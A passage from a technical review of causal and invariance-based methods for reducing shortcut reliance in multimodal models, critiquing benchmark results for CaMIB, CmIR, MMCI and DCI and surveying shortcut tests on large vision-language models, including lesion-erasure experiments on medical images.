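CaMIB and CmIR report results on the same sentiment benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the two-class figures leave out neutral clips. ITHP is a conventional multimodal method, and MMCI, MulDeF and GEAR are earlier causal methods.

| Source | Method | Seven classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMIB paper | CaMIB | 45.0 | 84.4 |
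| CaMIB paper | MMCI | 44.5 | 83.3 |
| CaMIB paper | ITHP | 43.0 | 81.2 |
| CmIR paper | CmIR | 48.5 | 84.4 |
| CmIR paper | MulDeF | 42.9 | 81.5 |
| CmIR paper | GEAR | – | 82.1 |
| CmIR paper | ITHP | 41.3 | 81.3 |

CaMIB's half-point lead over MMCI in seven-class accuracy is too small to mean much. CMU-MOSI contains only a little over 2,000 clips, so its test set must be smaller than that. Even with 2,000 test clips, a score of 45% would have a standard error of 1.1 points from sampling. Both models classify the same clips, which makes the difference between them somewhat more reliable than either score, but half a point is still only about ten clips in 2,000. Jiang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary over repeated runs.

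The ITHP scores are another sign that these comparisons are uncertain. The two papers share an author, Sijie Mai, but report seven-class accuracies of 43.0% and 41.3% for the same method. This 1.7-point gap is more than three times CaMIB's lead over MMCI. Mai is also an author of MMCI, so the strongest results on this benchmark come from one group of collaborators.

The comparison with ITHP is better evidence for CaMIB. CaMIB builds on ITHP's architecture, uses the same pretrained language model (DeBERTa) and has only 2.3% more parameters. CaMIB's two-class accuracy was 1.6 points higher than ITHP's on the ordinary version of CMU-MOSI and 3.2 points higher on the OOD version. A penalty that reduces reliance on a shortcut should widen the lead in this way. In seven-class accuracy, however, the lead grew only from 1.7 to 2.0 points.

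Comparisons with older methods are harder to interpret because the language model can affect accuracy as much as the penalty does. Jiang and colleagues compared versions of existing methods on ordinary CMU-MOSI. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa, a newer language model, raised two-class accuracy by 1.7 points for one method and 2.0 for another. A third method lost 1.9 points, and a fourth fell to 55.1%, presumably because its training failed.

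CmIR has the more impressive results. Its lead over ITHP in two-class accuracy rose from 1.1 points on the ordinary version to 3.1 on the OOD version. Its lead in seven-class accuracy rose from 2.1 points to 7.2, or to 5.5 if ITHP's higher published score is correct. CmIR's seven-class accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the OOD version than on the ordinary one. Mai and Han averaged these scores over five runs but did not report the spread.

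CmIR's advantage probably does not come from learning invariance across simulated environments, for the reasons given in the section on invariance penalties. Its penalties may help by regularising the model, as random annotations did for HINT and SCR. Or the cues that survive small changes in the features may happen to depend less on particular words. Comparing CmIR with a model that has noise or weight decay of similar strength, but no split into invariant and spurious parts, would help decide between these explanations.

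### Do the recent papers avoid the faults?

| | DCI | CaMIB | CmIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to choose settings | Not stated | Validation set | Validation set |
| In-distribution score from the model tested under shift | No | No | No |
| Similar conventional model on the shifted test | No | Yes, ITHP | Yes, ITHP |
| Variation between runs | Spread given | Not given | Average of five runs only |

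CaMIB and CmIR avoid the most serious fault, tuning on the test set, because their researchers used a validation set to choose among 50 random combinations of settings. The test then measures performance under a shift the models weren't tuned for, as long as the validation clips follow the training distribution. If the validation clips were shifted in the same way as the test clips, the search would favour models suited to that shift.

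CaMIB and CmIR treat words, faces and voices alike, so neither is built around the way the benchmark was made. The method that came with the benchmark, by contrast, subtracts the direct effect of the text, where the benchmark's shift occurs. DCI is closer to the older VQA methods because one of its dictionaries consists of frequent terms in medical questions.

All three papers still measure in-distribution accuracy on the standard version of the dataset, which has its own training split. Each method's drop in accuracy under a shift is therefore a difference between two separately trained models. It doesn't show whether the model that scored 84.4% on the shifted clips also does well on new clips that resemble its own training data. Holding out some training clips and testing the model on them would show this with almost no extra work.

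CaMIB's reported accuracy is also sensitive to its penalty weights. Jiang and colleagues report that seven-class accuracy on the OOD version dropped significantly when the weight on the disentanglement losses was 0.3 or 0.9, or when the weight on the recombination loss was 0.8. They selected 0.2 and 1.0 for the disentanglement losses (one for each version of the benchmark) and 0.9 for the recombination loss, so each poor value is only 0.1 away from a selected one. If a penalty works by gradually removing a shortcut, its effect should usually change smoothly with its weight. Sharp drops over such small changes suggest that random variation between runs is large compared with CaMIB's half-point lead over MMCI.

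### Noise is a different kind of shift

Several papers also test robustness by corrupting the input. The main tests of C3R, the attention-based instrument method, use noisy or missing modalities. Such tests measure whether a model still works when evidence is unclear or absent, which matters for real systems. But, like CmIR's simulated environments, they do not change which cues go with which labels, so a model may do well by recovering the shortcut from the corrupted input.

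Mai and Han ran the most demanding version of this test. They trained models on features mixed with Gaussian noise, then tested them with a different type of noise or with randomly deleted features. Averaged over seven noise levels, CmIR's two-class accuracy on CMU-MOSI was 86.7%, compared with 86.2% for the best competing method. On CMU-MOSEI, a larger sentiment dataset, the figures were 86.4% and 84.9%. CmIR's advantage was clearer in its average error on the sentiment scale from −3 to 3, which on CMU-MOSI was 0.69, compared with 0.84 for the best competitor.

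These tests suit CmIR particularly well, because its invariance term trains the encoder to ignore noise in the features. The results also vary a good deal. C-MIB, a competing method, scored 73.1% on CMU-MOSEI at a noise level of 0.5, but 82.0% at 0.6 and 86.5% at 0.7. More noise should not make a model more accurate, so differences of a point or two at any single noise level are not reliable.

### Broader tests

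VQA-CP tests one kind of shortcut in one dataset, and researchers soon adapted their methods to it. Two other projects from the same period tested many methods the same way on many datasets. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, which gives every method the same tuning effort on seven image datasets, each covering several domains. With careful tuning, ERM did about as well as IRM and other specialised methods. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collected shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Accuracy was substantially lower under these shifts, and existing methods, including IRM, did not eliminate the drop.

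Those results are less favourable to invariance penalties than the results of experiments that planted a cue in text, probably because the environments in those experiments were designed around the cue. Hospitals differ in staining, equipment and patients simultaneously, and the differences between training hospitals may not match those at a new one. But DomainBed and WILDS mostly contain single-modality data, so they do not test shortcuts that pass from one modality to another.

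VQA-VS, a 2022 benchmark by Si, Meng and colleagues, comes closer to a broad test for multimodal models. It has several shifted test sets, each aimed at a different shortcut in the question, the image, or a combination of the two. The team also meant it to end the practices that the 2020 audit had criticised, including selecting models on the test set. They found that methods designed for one type of shortcut did not generalise to all of the test sets, as one would expect if the methods had mainly learned to counteract one known pattern.

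GQA-OOD avoids the problem of comparing separately trained models. Reich and Schultz explain that it keeps GQA's original training data and sorts the evaluation questions by how common their answers are for that type of question. Each model is trained once and scored on both common and rare answers. UpDn scored 63.2% on common answers and 43.7% on rare ones, and LXMERT scored 65.5% and 47.1%. The two scores would show whether a penalty raised accuracy on rare answers by lowering it on common ones.

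## Ablations, probes and direct tests of reliance

A better score on shifted data does not show which part of a method produced the gain, or whether the model stopped using the shortcut. Three further tests can help. An ablation removes one part of a method, such as a loss term, retrains the model, and compares its accuracy with the full model's. A probe tests whether the shortcut can be predicted from the model's representation. An input test changes or shuffles part of the input, holds the rest fixed, and measures how the model's answers or accuracy change.

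Each test addresses a different meaning of removal. An ablation can provide evidence of stable accuracy if researchers run it on both original and shifted data. Probes test whether information about the shortcut has been erased from the model's representations, while input tests check whether the model's predictions still rely on the shortcut. Shuffling a whole modality is an imprecise input test because it changes much more than the shortcut.

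An ablation on ordinary data alone can be misleading, because a loss term that removes a predictive shortcut should look harmful there. Suppose a term makes a model follow the words instead of the smile. Removing it would raise accuracy from 75% to 85% on data like the training data, but lower it from 75% to 10% in the shifted test.

### CaMIB and MMCI

Jiang and colleagues ran the CaMIB ablations on the ordinary version of CMU-MOSI, and every removal lowered accuracy. Removing the instrument term caused nearly the largest drop of any change they tried. Removing the uniformity loss, which makes predictions from the shortcut branch uninformative, caused the smallest drop, and removing recombination caused a larger one.

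According to the paper, the uniformity loss has a small effect because the shortcut branch has little information about the label to begin with. But if so, that branch cannot contain a strong shortcut.

To further support the uniformity loss, they replaced it with a loss that trains the shortcut branch to predict the label, and accuracy fell sharply. Besides removing the uniformity loss, this change encourages the network to move genuine evidence out of the causal branch, which could lower accuracy even in data without shortcuts.

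MMCI, an earlier method from the same group, has no instrument, so it gives a clearer view of the other two terms. It represents a clip as a graph whose nodes are words, moments of sound and moments of video. For each link between two nodes, a small network divides the attention between a causal branch and a shortcut branch. MMCI then applies a uniformity loss and a recombination loss much like CaMIB's. In the MMCI paper, Jiang and colleagues report these accuracies on ordinary CMU-MOSI, in percent:

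| Version of MMCI | Two classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.3 | 47.6 |
| No explicit separation of the branches | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| Shortcut branch trained to predict the label | 83.2 | 40.3 |
| No recombination | 86.9 | 42.8 |
| Recombination with fixed pairs | 87.9 | 46.0 |
| Shortcut attention fixed at 0.5 | 88.4 | 48.0 |

The fixed-pair version is a useful control because it combines each clip's causal features with the same clip's shortcut features, which leaves the correlation between shortcut and label intact. Removing recombination lowers seven-class accuracy by 4.8 points and two-class accuracy by 2.4 points. The fixed-pair version recovers 3.2 and 1.0 of those points respectively, and breaking the correlation cannot explain that part of the gain.

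Random pairing adds another 1.6 and 1.4 points. The test set has 686 clips, so 1.6 points is 11 clips, and sampling alone gives each seven-class score a standard error of about 1.9 points. The paper does not report how much these scores vary between training runs.

Ignoring a shortcut could improve accuracy on ordinary data if the shortcut matches the label only by chance in the training set. CMU-MOSI has only 1,284 training clips, so some cues will match the label by chance. The MMCI paper gives the example of black clothing, which appears in 13 positive and 8 negative training videos. If clothing had nothing to do with sentiment and half of all videos were positive, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time. A model that ignored the pattern would do better on new clips from the same source. But weight decay and other ordinary regularisers also make models less likely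 to learn accidental patterns, so this kind of improvement would not show that a causal term works as intended.

Neither the CaMIB paper nor the MMCI paper reports an ablation on the out-of-distribution (OOD) version of CMU-MOSI. The CaMIB paper varies the loss weights on that dataset, but one weight controls both the instrument term and the uniformity loss, and it is never set to zero. The MMCI paper also trains on CMU-MOSI and tests on CMU-MOSEI, and vice versa. In these tests, MMCI beats another causal method, SuCI, by 0.9 and 1.3 points, but the paper does not test which of MMCI's terms produce the gain.

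CaMIB's results with text alone raise a further doubt about its instrument, the attention vector. This vector is supposed to capture dependencies between modalities, but CaMIB's seven-class accuracy was higher with text alone (50.4%) than with all three modalities (48.0%). Its lead over ITHP, the conventional method it builds on, was 8.1 points with text alone and 1.7 with all three. Much of CaMIB's advantage on this measure therefore does not depend on combining modalities. In two-class accuracy, however, its lead was larger with all three modalities (1.6 points) than with text alone (0.8).

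### DCI

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of DCI on three ordinary datasets, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. The first two mostly contain radiology questions, and PathVQA covers pathology. They did not report ablations on SLAKE-CP. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

| Version of DCI | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither causal module | 78.3 | 83.0 | 59.9 |
| Instrument only | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
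| Backdoor adjustment only | 80.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Both modules | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |
| Both, without the relevance term | 80.9 | 85.2 | 64.3 |
| Both, without the independence term | 82.0 | 86.2 | 64.8 |
| Both, without the exclusion term | 81.8 | 88.1 | 65.1 |
| Both, with random confounder dictionaries | 76.5 | 83.6 | 59.4 |

The instrument alone adds 3.1, 2.2 and 1.2 points. Dropping the independence term, which is supposed to keep the confounder out of the instrument, lowers performance by between 0.5 and 2.4 points.

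The relevance term, which makes the instrument informative about the fused features, matters more. Without it, DCI does about as well as it does with no instrument module (80.9% against 80.9%, 85.2% against 85.8%, and 64.3% against 63.9%). A valid instrument needs to be informative about the fused features, but so does any vector that supplies all of the decoder's evidence.

The exclusion term also raises accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points, even though it penalises a dependence that a valid instrument should have. A term can therefore improve accuracy without enforcing the condition it is named after.

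As a control for the backdoor module, Xu and colleagues replaced the confounder dictionaries with random vectors. Accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points, so the contents of the dictionaries matter. This differs from the visual-grounding experiments on VQA-CP, where useless annotations worked as well as human ones. However, the random dictionaries did worse than having no backdoor module (81.4%, 85.2% and 61.1%), so they harmed the model, and comparing against them overstates the value of the real dictionaries. Vectors for organs and symptoms could also help a model answer medical questions whether or not they represent confounders.

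### Controls for a learned instrument

A similar control would replace the instrument with something that has no causal justification. In CaMIB, the replacement could be a fixed random vector, the attention vector of a randomly chosen clip, or a plain average of the modalities. If the random vector worked as well as the instrument, the term would be acting as a general regulariser. If only the average worked as well, the benefit would come from encouraging the modalities to agree.

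The natural control for DCI would keep the instrument's networks and set the weights of all three mutual-information terms to zero. Xu and colleagues removed the terms only one at a time, so their results do not separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the extra layers.

Researchers should also test each version on shifted data and on inputs in which only the shortcut has been changed. The evidence for a causal explanation would be stronger if the learned instrument reduced the number of answers that change with the shortcut and its substitutes did not.

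### Fisher information by modality

Gat and colleagues measured how their functional-entropy penalty changed each modality's share of the total Fisher information, which reflects how sensitive predictions are to small changes in that modality. On Colored MNIST, the penalty raised shape's share from almost zero to more than colour's.

This confirms that the penalty affects training as intended, but it is weak evidence of lower reliance on colour, because the penalty directly rewards Fisher information. The share for colour can also fall without the model becoming less sensitive to colour. If the value for colour stayed at 4 while the value for shape rose from 0.04 to 6, the share for colour would drop from 99% to 40%.

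The penalty also made the shares more even on SocialIQ, a dataset in which a model is given a video, a question and a proposed answer, and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. The model barely used the question without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised validation accuracy from 63.9% to 67.9%.

A later study suggests that this gain did not require the video or the question. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, trained a model on the proposed answers alone and got 68.7%. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 66.7% with no training on the dataset, because correct answers tend to sound positive.

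### Shuffling a modality

The perceptual score measures how much accuracy a trained model loses when a modality comes from the wrong example. For modality $M$, it is

$$P_M=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-\mathrm{Acc}_{M\text{ shuffled}}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a normalising factor. With $Z=1$, the score is simply the loss in accuracy. Setting $Z$ to the model's own accuracy makes it easier to compare strong and weak models.

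Gat and colleagues used the score to check whether the functional-entropy penalty, which they had added to Clark and colleagues' Learned-Mixin+H, increases the use of images on VQA-CP. The image score in the table is the number of points the model loses when the images are shuffled.

| Questions | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Image score without penalty | Image score with penalty |
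|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2 | 54.2 | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Yes/no | 73.8 | 74.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Number | 37.4 | 44.0 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Other | 46.1 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 35.9 |

The penalty raised accuracy by 2.0 points with the right images and by 2.8 points with the wrong ones. Most of the gain was on number questions, where all of it remained after the images were shuffled. The gain therefore did not come from a larger contribution by the image, which the penalty was meant to produce. The published scores normalised by model accuracy favour the penalty, at 47.2% against 45.4%, but they do not match the paper's formula. Applying that formula to the paper's other figures gives 44.8% with the penalty and 48.0% without it.

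The same study explains the success of CSS, a method that creates counterfactual training examples by masking important objects or words. A model trained with CSS answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones. The new examples had evened out the answer frequencies. For questions beginning with "has", for example, "yes" was never correct in the original training data but usually correct in the test. CSS raised the share of "yes" answers in training to half, and the trained model then always answered "yes" to these questions. Gat and colleagues also trained Learned-Mixin+H on the original images and questions with the answers from CSS's examples. It scored 57.5%, against 57.9% for CSS, so the masking added almost nothing to the score.

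A perceptual score measures a modality's contribution to accuracy, which can differ greatly from reliance. For the model that always follows the smile, shuffling the smiles changes half of the answers in every environment, but the score varies. In the pooled training data, accuracy falls from 85% to 50%, a score of 35 points. In the shifted test, accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, a score of −40. If the smile matched the label half the time, the score would be zero. Counting the answers that change after shuffling avoids this problem.

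*SHAPE* (2022) objects that shuffling makes the modalities independent of each other, and so tests the model on a different data distribution. It adds that swaps between examples of the same class and swaps between examples of different classes can have opposite effects on accuracy, which cancel out in the average. When the shortcut is a few words at the start of a question, shuffling whole questions also cannot distinguish reliance on those words from legitimate use of the rest.

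### Masking words and editing images

Patil and colleagues came closer to testing individual shortcuts. Their sufficiency score measures how much of a model's certainty remains when it receives the image and only the opening words of the question:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i^s)\,\|\,u\big)}{\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,u\big)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the full input, $x_i^s$ is the input with the rest of the question masked, $f$ is the model's prediction and $u$ is the uniform distribution. In the words-and-smile example, the most accurate predictor on the pooled data has 0.39 bits of certainty from the smile alone and 0.49 from both cues, so the smile's sufficiency is about 80%. It is zero for a predictor that uses only the words.

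ATE-D and TE-D both lowered the score for questions beginning with "Are these" and "Is this person". This is useful evidence of lower reliance on those phrases, but it covers only two question types and a single training run. The score can also fall because a model becomes more certain about complete questions, even if its response to the opening words does not change.

Their other input test uses images edited to remove objects that are irrelevant to the question. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies, in percent.

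| Model | VQA-CP | With edited images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 41.2 | 35.0 | 6.2 |
| LXMERT with a variant of IRM | 42.7 | 36.5 | 6.2 |
| LXMERT with ATE-D | 42.2 | 35.8 | 6.4 |
| LXMERT with TE-D | 43.4 | 36.7 | 6.7 |

Patil and colleagues conclude that their methods improve robustness to irrelevant objects because both are more accurate than LXMERT on the edited images. But both were already more accurate on the original images, and their accuracy fell slightly more than LXMERT's when the images were edited. The invariance penalty did not reduce the drop either. These totals therefore don't show lower reliance on the removed objects. Comparing each model's answers on the original and edited versions of the same image would be a more sensitive test.

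They also trained a probe on the supposed confounders that ATE-D extracts, not on the corrected features. It predicted the right answer 25% of the time, and its answers were less varied than those from unbiased features. Reversing ATE-D's correction, so that it strengthened features similar to the confounders, significantly reduced OOD accuracy. Both results suggest that ATE-D found something related to the dataset's biases, but they don't show whether a probe could still detect those biases after the correction.

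### Reading the shortcut after debiasing

Debiasing a language model often makes the shortcut easier to read from the model's internal representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied BERT models trained to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. A common shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever all the words in the second sentence also appear in the first.

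The researchers trained a linear probe to detect this overlap from each model's representation. They measured accuracy and compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the overlap labels without the representation divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the overlap is easier to extract. The last column gives accuracy on examples where the overlap is misleading.

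| Model | Probe accuracy | Compression | Accuracy when overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 77.4% | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 91.7% | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss | 93.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Product of experts is Clark and colleagues' method with the shortcut model's weight fixed at 1. Debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that a shortcut model already gets right. Both made the models much more accurate on the misleading examples, but also made the overlap easier to extract with a probe. Mendelson and Belinkov found the same general pattern for other biases and datasets.

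One possible explanation is that a model has to recognise overlap to treat those sentences more carefully. Another is that the model overcorrects by treating overlap as evidence against the usual answer. This would also improve its accuracy on the misleading examples, and would also require it to encode overlap. The probe cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the model became more accurate under a shift without erasing the information about overlap.

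Debiasing does not always have this effect. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) used the same kind of probe on three datasets. All of the existing debiasing methods it tested made at least one bias easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did. Its own method, DCT, which works on the features rather than only on the predictions, did not do this for any bias.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to multimodal penalties. The MMCI paper plots the features from its two branches, and the causal features cluster clearly by sentiment while the shortcut features are more mixed. The plot shows how readable the sentiment label is in each branch, but it doesn't show which branch encodes the shortcut. Some strongly positive and negative clips remain distinguishable in the shortcut branch, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the uniformity loss cannot guarantee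 a clean separation. A more informative probe would test whether background colour, or the presence of a word such as "Also", can be predicted from the causal branch.

It is also unclear whether the multimodal penalties improve the features or only how the final layer uses them. Group DRO, the image-classifier method mentioned earlier, mostly improved how the final layer used them. Researchers could check this for CaMIB by training the network with and without its causal losses, freezing both versions, and fitting a new final layer to each on the same balanced data. If the two then performed equally well under a shift, the losses would have changed little beyond the final layer. The papers on CaMIB, MMCI and DCI do not report this comparison.

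## Shortcuts in large pretrained vision-language models

Most of the methods covered so far train a model for one task. Large pretrained models instead learn from images and text gathered across the web, and one model handles holiday photographs, charts and X-rays. CLIP, an early example, learns to match images with their captions and classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Multimodal language models, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4, answer questions about images in free text. There is good evidence that these models rely on shortcuts, but much less evidence on whether a penalty can prevent this.

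### Visual cues

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for visual shortcuts. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear near it, such as a road, and filters remove the unsuitable ones. An object detector then scores a large set of images for each remaining cue. SpurLens takes the 50 or 100 highest-scoring images and the same number of lowest-scoring ones, and asks the model in three different wordings whether it sees a hydrant.

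If every image contains a hydrant, the difference in "yes" answers between the two groups measures how much recognition depends on the cue. If no image contains one, it measures how often the cue triggers a hallucination, a report of an object that isn't there. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest difference. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers for objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

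| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Recognition fell by 10 to 20 points when the cue was absent, and hallucinations were 5 to 23 times as common when it was present. The gaps can't be used to rank the models, because SpurLens can choose a different cue for each model.

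Choosing the largest gap also inflates the results. With 100 images on each side and accuracy of about 90%, the gap for a cue with no effect has a standard error of about 4 points, and the largest of ten such independent gaps would average about 6.5 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the effects are real, but the published effect sizes are probably somewhat too high.

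Images with and without a road also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden. In a more controlled test, the researchers deleted the image patches that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The outline of the deleted patches may have revealed some objects, but it is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups.

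On a dataset chosen for its strong shortcuts, warning Qwen2-VL about the shortcut did not narrow its recognition gap, which was 6.2 points with the ordinary prompt and 8.1 points when the prompt named the strongest cue. Simple classifiers trained on an image encoder's features, without a language model, had an average gap of about 6 points, so at least some of the reliance on shortcuts starts in the encoder.

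*MM-SpuBench* (2024) is a broader but less controlled test. It uses images that CLIP misclassified and 2,400 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4V wrote about them, covering nine kinds of misleading cue, including background, colour and relative size. GPT-4V answered 80.9% correctly, Claude 3 Opus 77.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.1%, while some small open models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The scores don't separate reliance on shortcuts from general ability, because the benchmark has no matching images without the misleading cue, and an image that CLIP misclassified may simply be hard to recognise.

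In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and others tested CLIP on photographs of animals against common and unusual backgrounds. CLIP was notably less accurate when the background was unusual.

### Answering without the image

Researchers can test for shortcuts in the text by removing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six benchmarks without the images and without telling them the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without access to the X-rays, it beat both the leading multimodal models and the radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

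The figure of 70% to 80% includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If we subtract the 20% expected by chance from both scores, it kept only about 57%.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, but three models guessing independently at random would remove 49%. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is below chance. This score may reflect reliance on text, since a model that always repeated its text-only answer would score zero on these questions, but they may also be unusually hard.

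*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) identified one such textual shortcut. The researchers selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for chance. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, so it had apparently been using the original options as a clue. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response.

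Some benchmarks are much harder to answer from text alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. The benefit of images also varies between models. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, patients' images added 14 to 20 points to the scores of frontier models, but less than 6 points to those of specialised medical models.

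A model's accuracy without an image doesn't show what it relies on when it has one. In the words-and-smile example, the most accurate predictor on the training data follows the smile whenever the two cues conflict. Without the video, it can use only the words, but it is still right 75% of the time, which is 88% of its accuracy with the video.

### Erasing only the evidence

A more precise test removes the evidence for one answer and keeps the rest of the image. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues did this in November 2026 with nine current commercial models (*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*). They used software to replace 219 lesions, such as polyps and tumours, with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact.

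Their main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images on which the model answers "absent" or refers the case, minus the same share for the control images. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. The table shows one model from each company.

| Model | Correct on images with the lesion | Reports the erased lesion | Evidence sensitivity gap |
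|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.31 |

None of the nine models reported a lesion when the researchers replaced the image with plain grey. The models instead responded with a request for a better image, which the prompt allowed. A model can therefore pass the missing-image test and still report findings that the image no longer shows.

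Medical specialists checked 36 erased images and, in interim results, still saw the finding in 16, so some erasures were incomplete. But the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the 20 images that the specialists accepted. The surrounding tissue or a visible instrument may have suggested a lesion, but the experiment doesn't identify the cue.

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studied a related conflict, using images that contradict what a model might expect. One shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Across eleven open models, the image determined the answer in 64% to 82% of these conflicts. Blurring the unexpected object made models favour the expected answer more, while greying out an equally large area elsewhere had almost no effect.

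They also found a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the network) that carry evidence from the image to the answer. Disabling these heads made some answers revert to the expected one. Strengthening them corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had given the expected answer despite the image.

These experiments show that models rely on something other than the relevant evidence, and sometimes where in the network this happens, but not which training choice caused it. The model could have learned the association when its image encoder or language model was pretrained, during later training on questions and answers, or from copies of the benchmark online. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that training rewards models for answering from text when text is enough. Testing this would require training models that differ in only one of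 these respects.

### Penalties and interventions on pretrained models

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, apply invariance to CLIP. Their method, CLIP-ICM, collects interventional data, uses it to estimate a linear projection of CLIP's features, and predicts from the projected features. The projection is meant to keep factors that are stable across environments and discard those that vary. The method takes little compute because it does not retrain CLIP.

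A simplified case shows why interventions help. Suppose an image's features are $z=o\,a+g\,b$, where the numbers $o$ and $g$ describe the object and the background, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed vectors that point in different directions. If two images differ only in background, their features differ by a multiple of $b$. Projecting the features onto the directions perpendicular to $b$ removes the background completely and keeps part of $a$, even if object and background always occur together in the original data. However, any cue that the interventions leave unchanged, such as lighting, stays in the features.

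Song and colleagues report significant improvements over CLIP on several out-of-distribution datasets. But retraining only the final layer can also help a lot, so an improvement over unmodified CLIP isn't enough to show that the projection found causal factors. The best test of the causal part would be to compare the method with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same features and data.

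Other methods get their environments from language. *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) connects CLIP's training objective to invariant risk minimisation. It treats the words in a caption that name the class as causal factors and the other words as descriptions of the environment. In "a dog on grass", "dog" would be causal and "on grass" environmental. This division depends on the task, since grass matters if the question is where the dog is. Captions also leave out many cues. The argument concerns an optimally trained model, so real CLIP models may still rely on backgrounds. *CoDoL* (2025) adds the image's domain, such as "sketch", to CLIP's prompt, which requires knowing the domain.

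Generated or retrieved images can also supply interventions. In *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues use an image generator to make counterfactual images, then train the model's prompts to match the causal features. They report particularly strong results on unseen categories. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), Gurram and colleagues describe CORAL, a training method that pairs each medical image with a similar one that has a different correct answer, and penalises answers that stay the same when the image is replaced. This directly discourages a model from ignoring the image, but the model could avoid the penalty by reacting to the wrong part of the image.

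Gurram and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with plain fine-tuning, although their method changes the training examples rather than adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on medical images that included erased lesions and control edits. After the first stage of training, the evidence sensitivity gap averaged 0.74 over three runs with these edited images and 0.28 without them. Training on more lesion-free images, so that "absent" was the right answer equally often, did not produce the same improvement.

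The final model, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6% of erased lesions. But it did no better than the original Qwen model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each with one frame that showed a polyp and one from the same video that didn't. Both models had a gap of 0.24, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 4 Argon. Training greatly reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues in edited images but didn't make it better at distinguishing real frames.

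### Obstacles at this scale

Web data has no environment labels. Websites or dates could serve as environments if the shortcut's relation to the answer differed between them. But websites also differ in subject matter, so a penalty could suppress useful evidence along with the shortcut.

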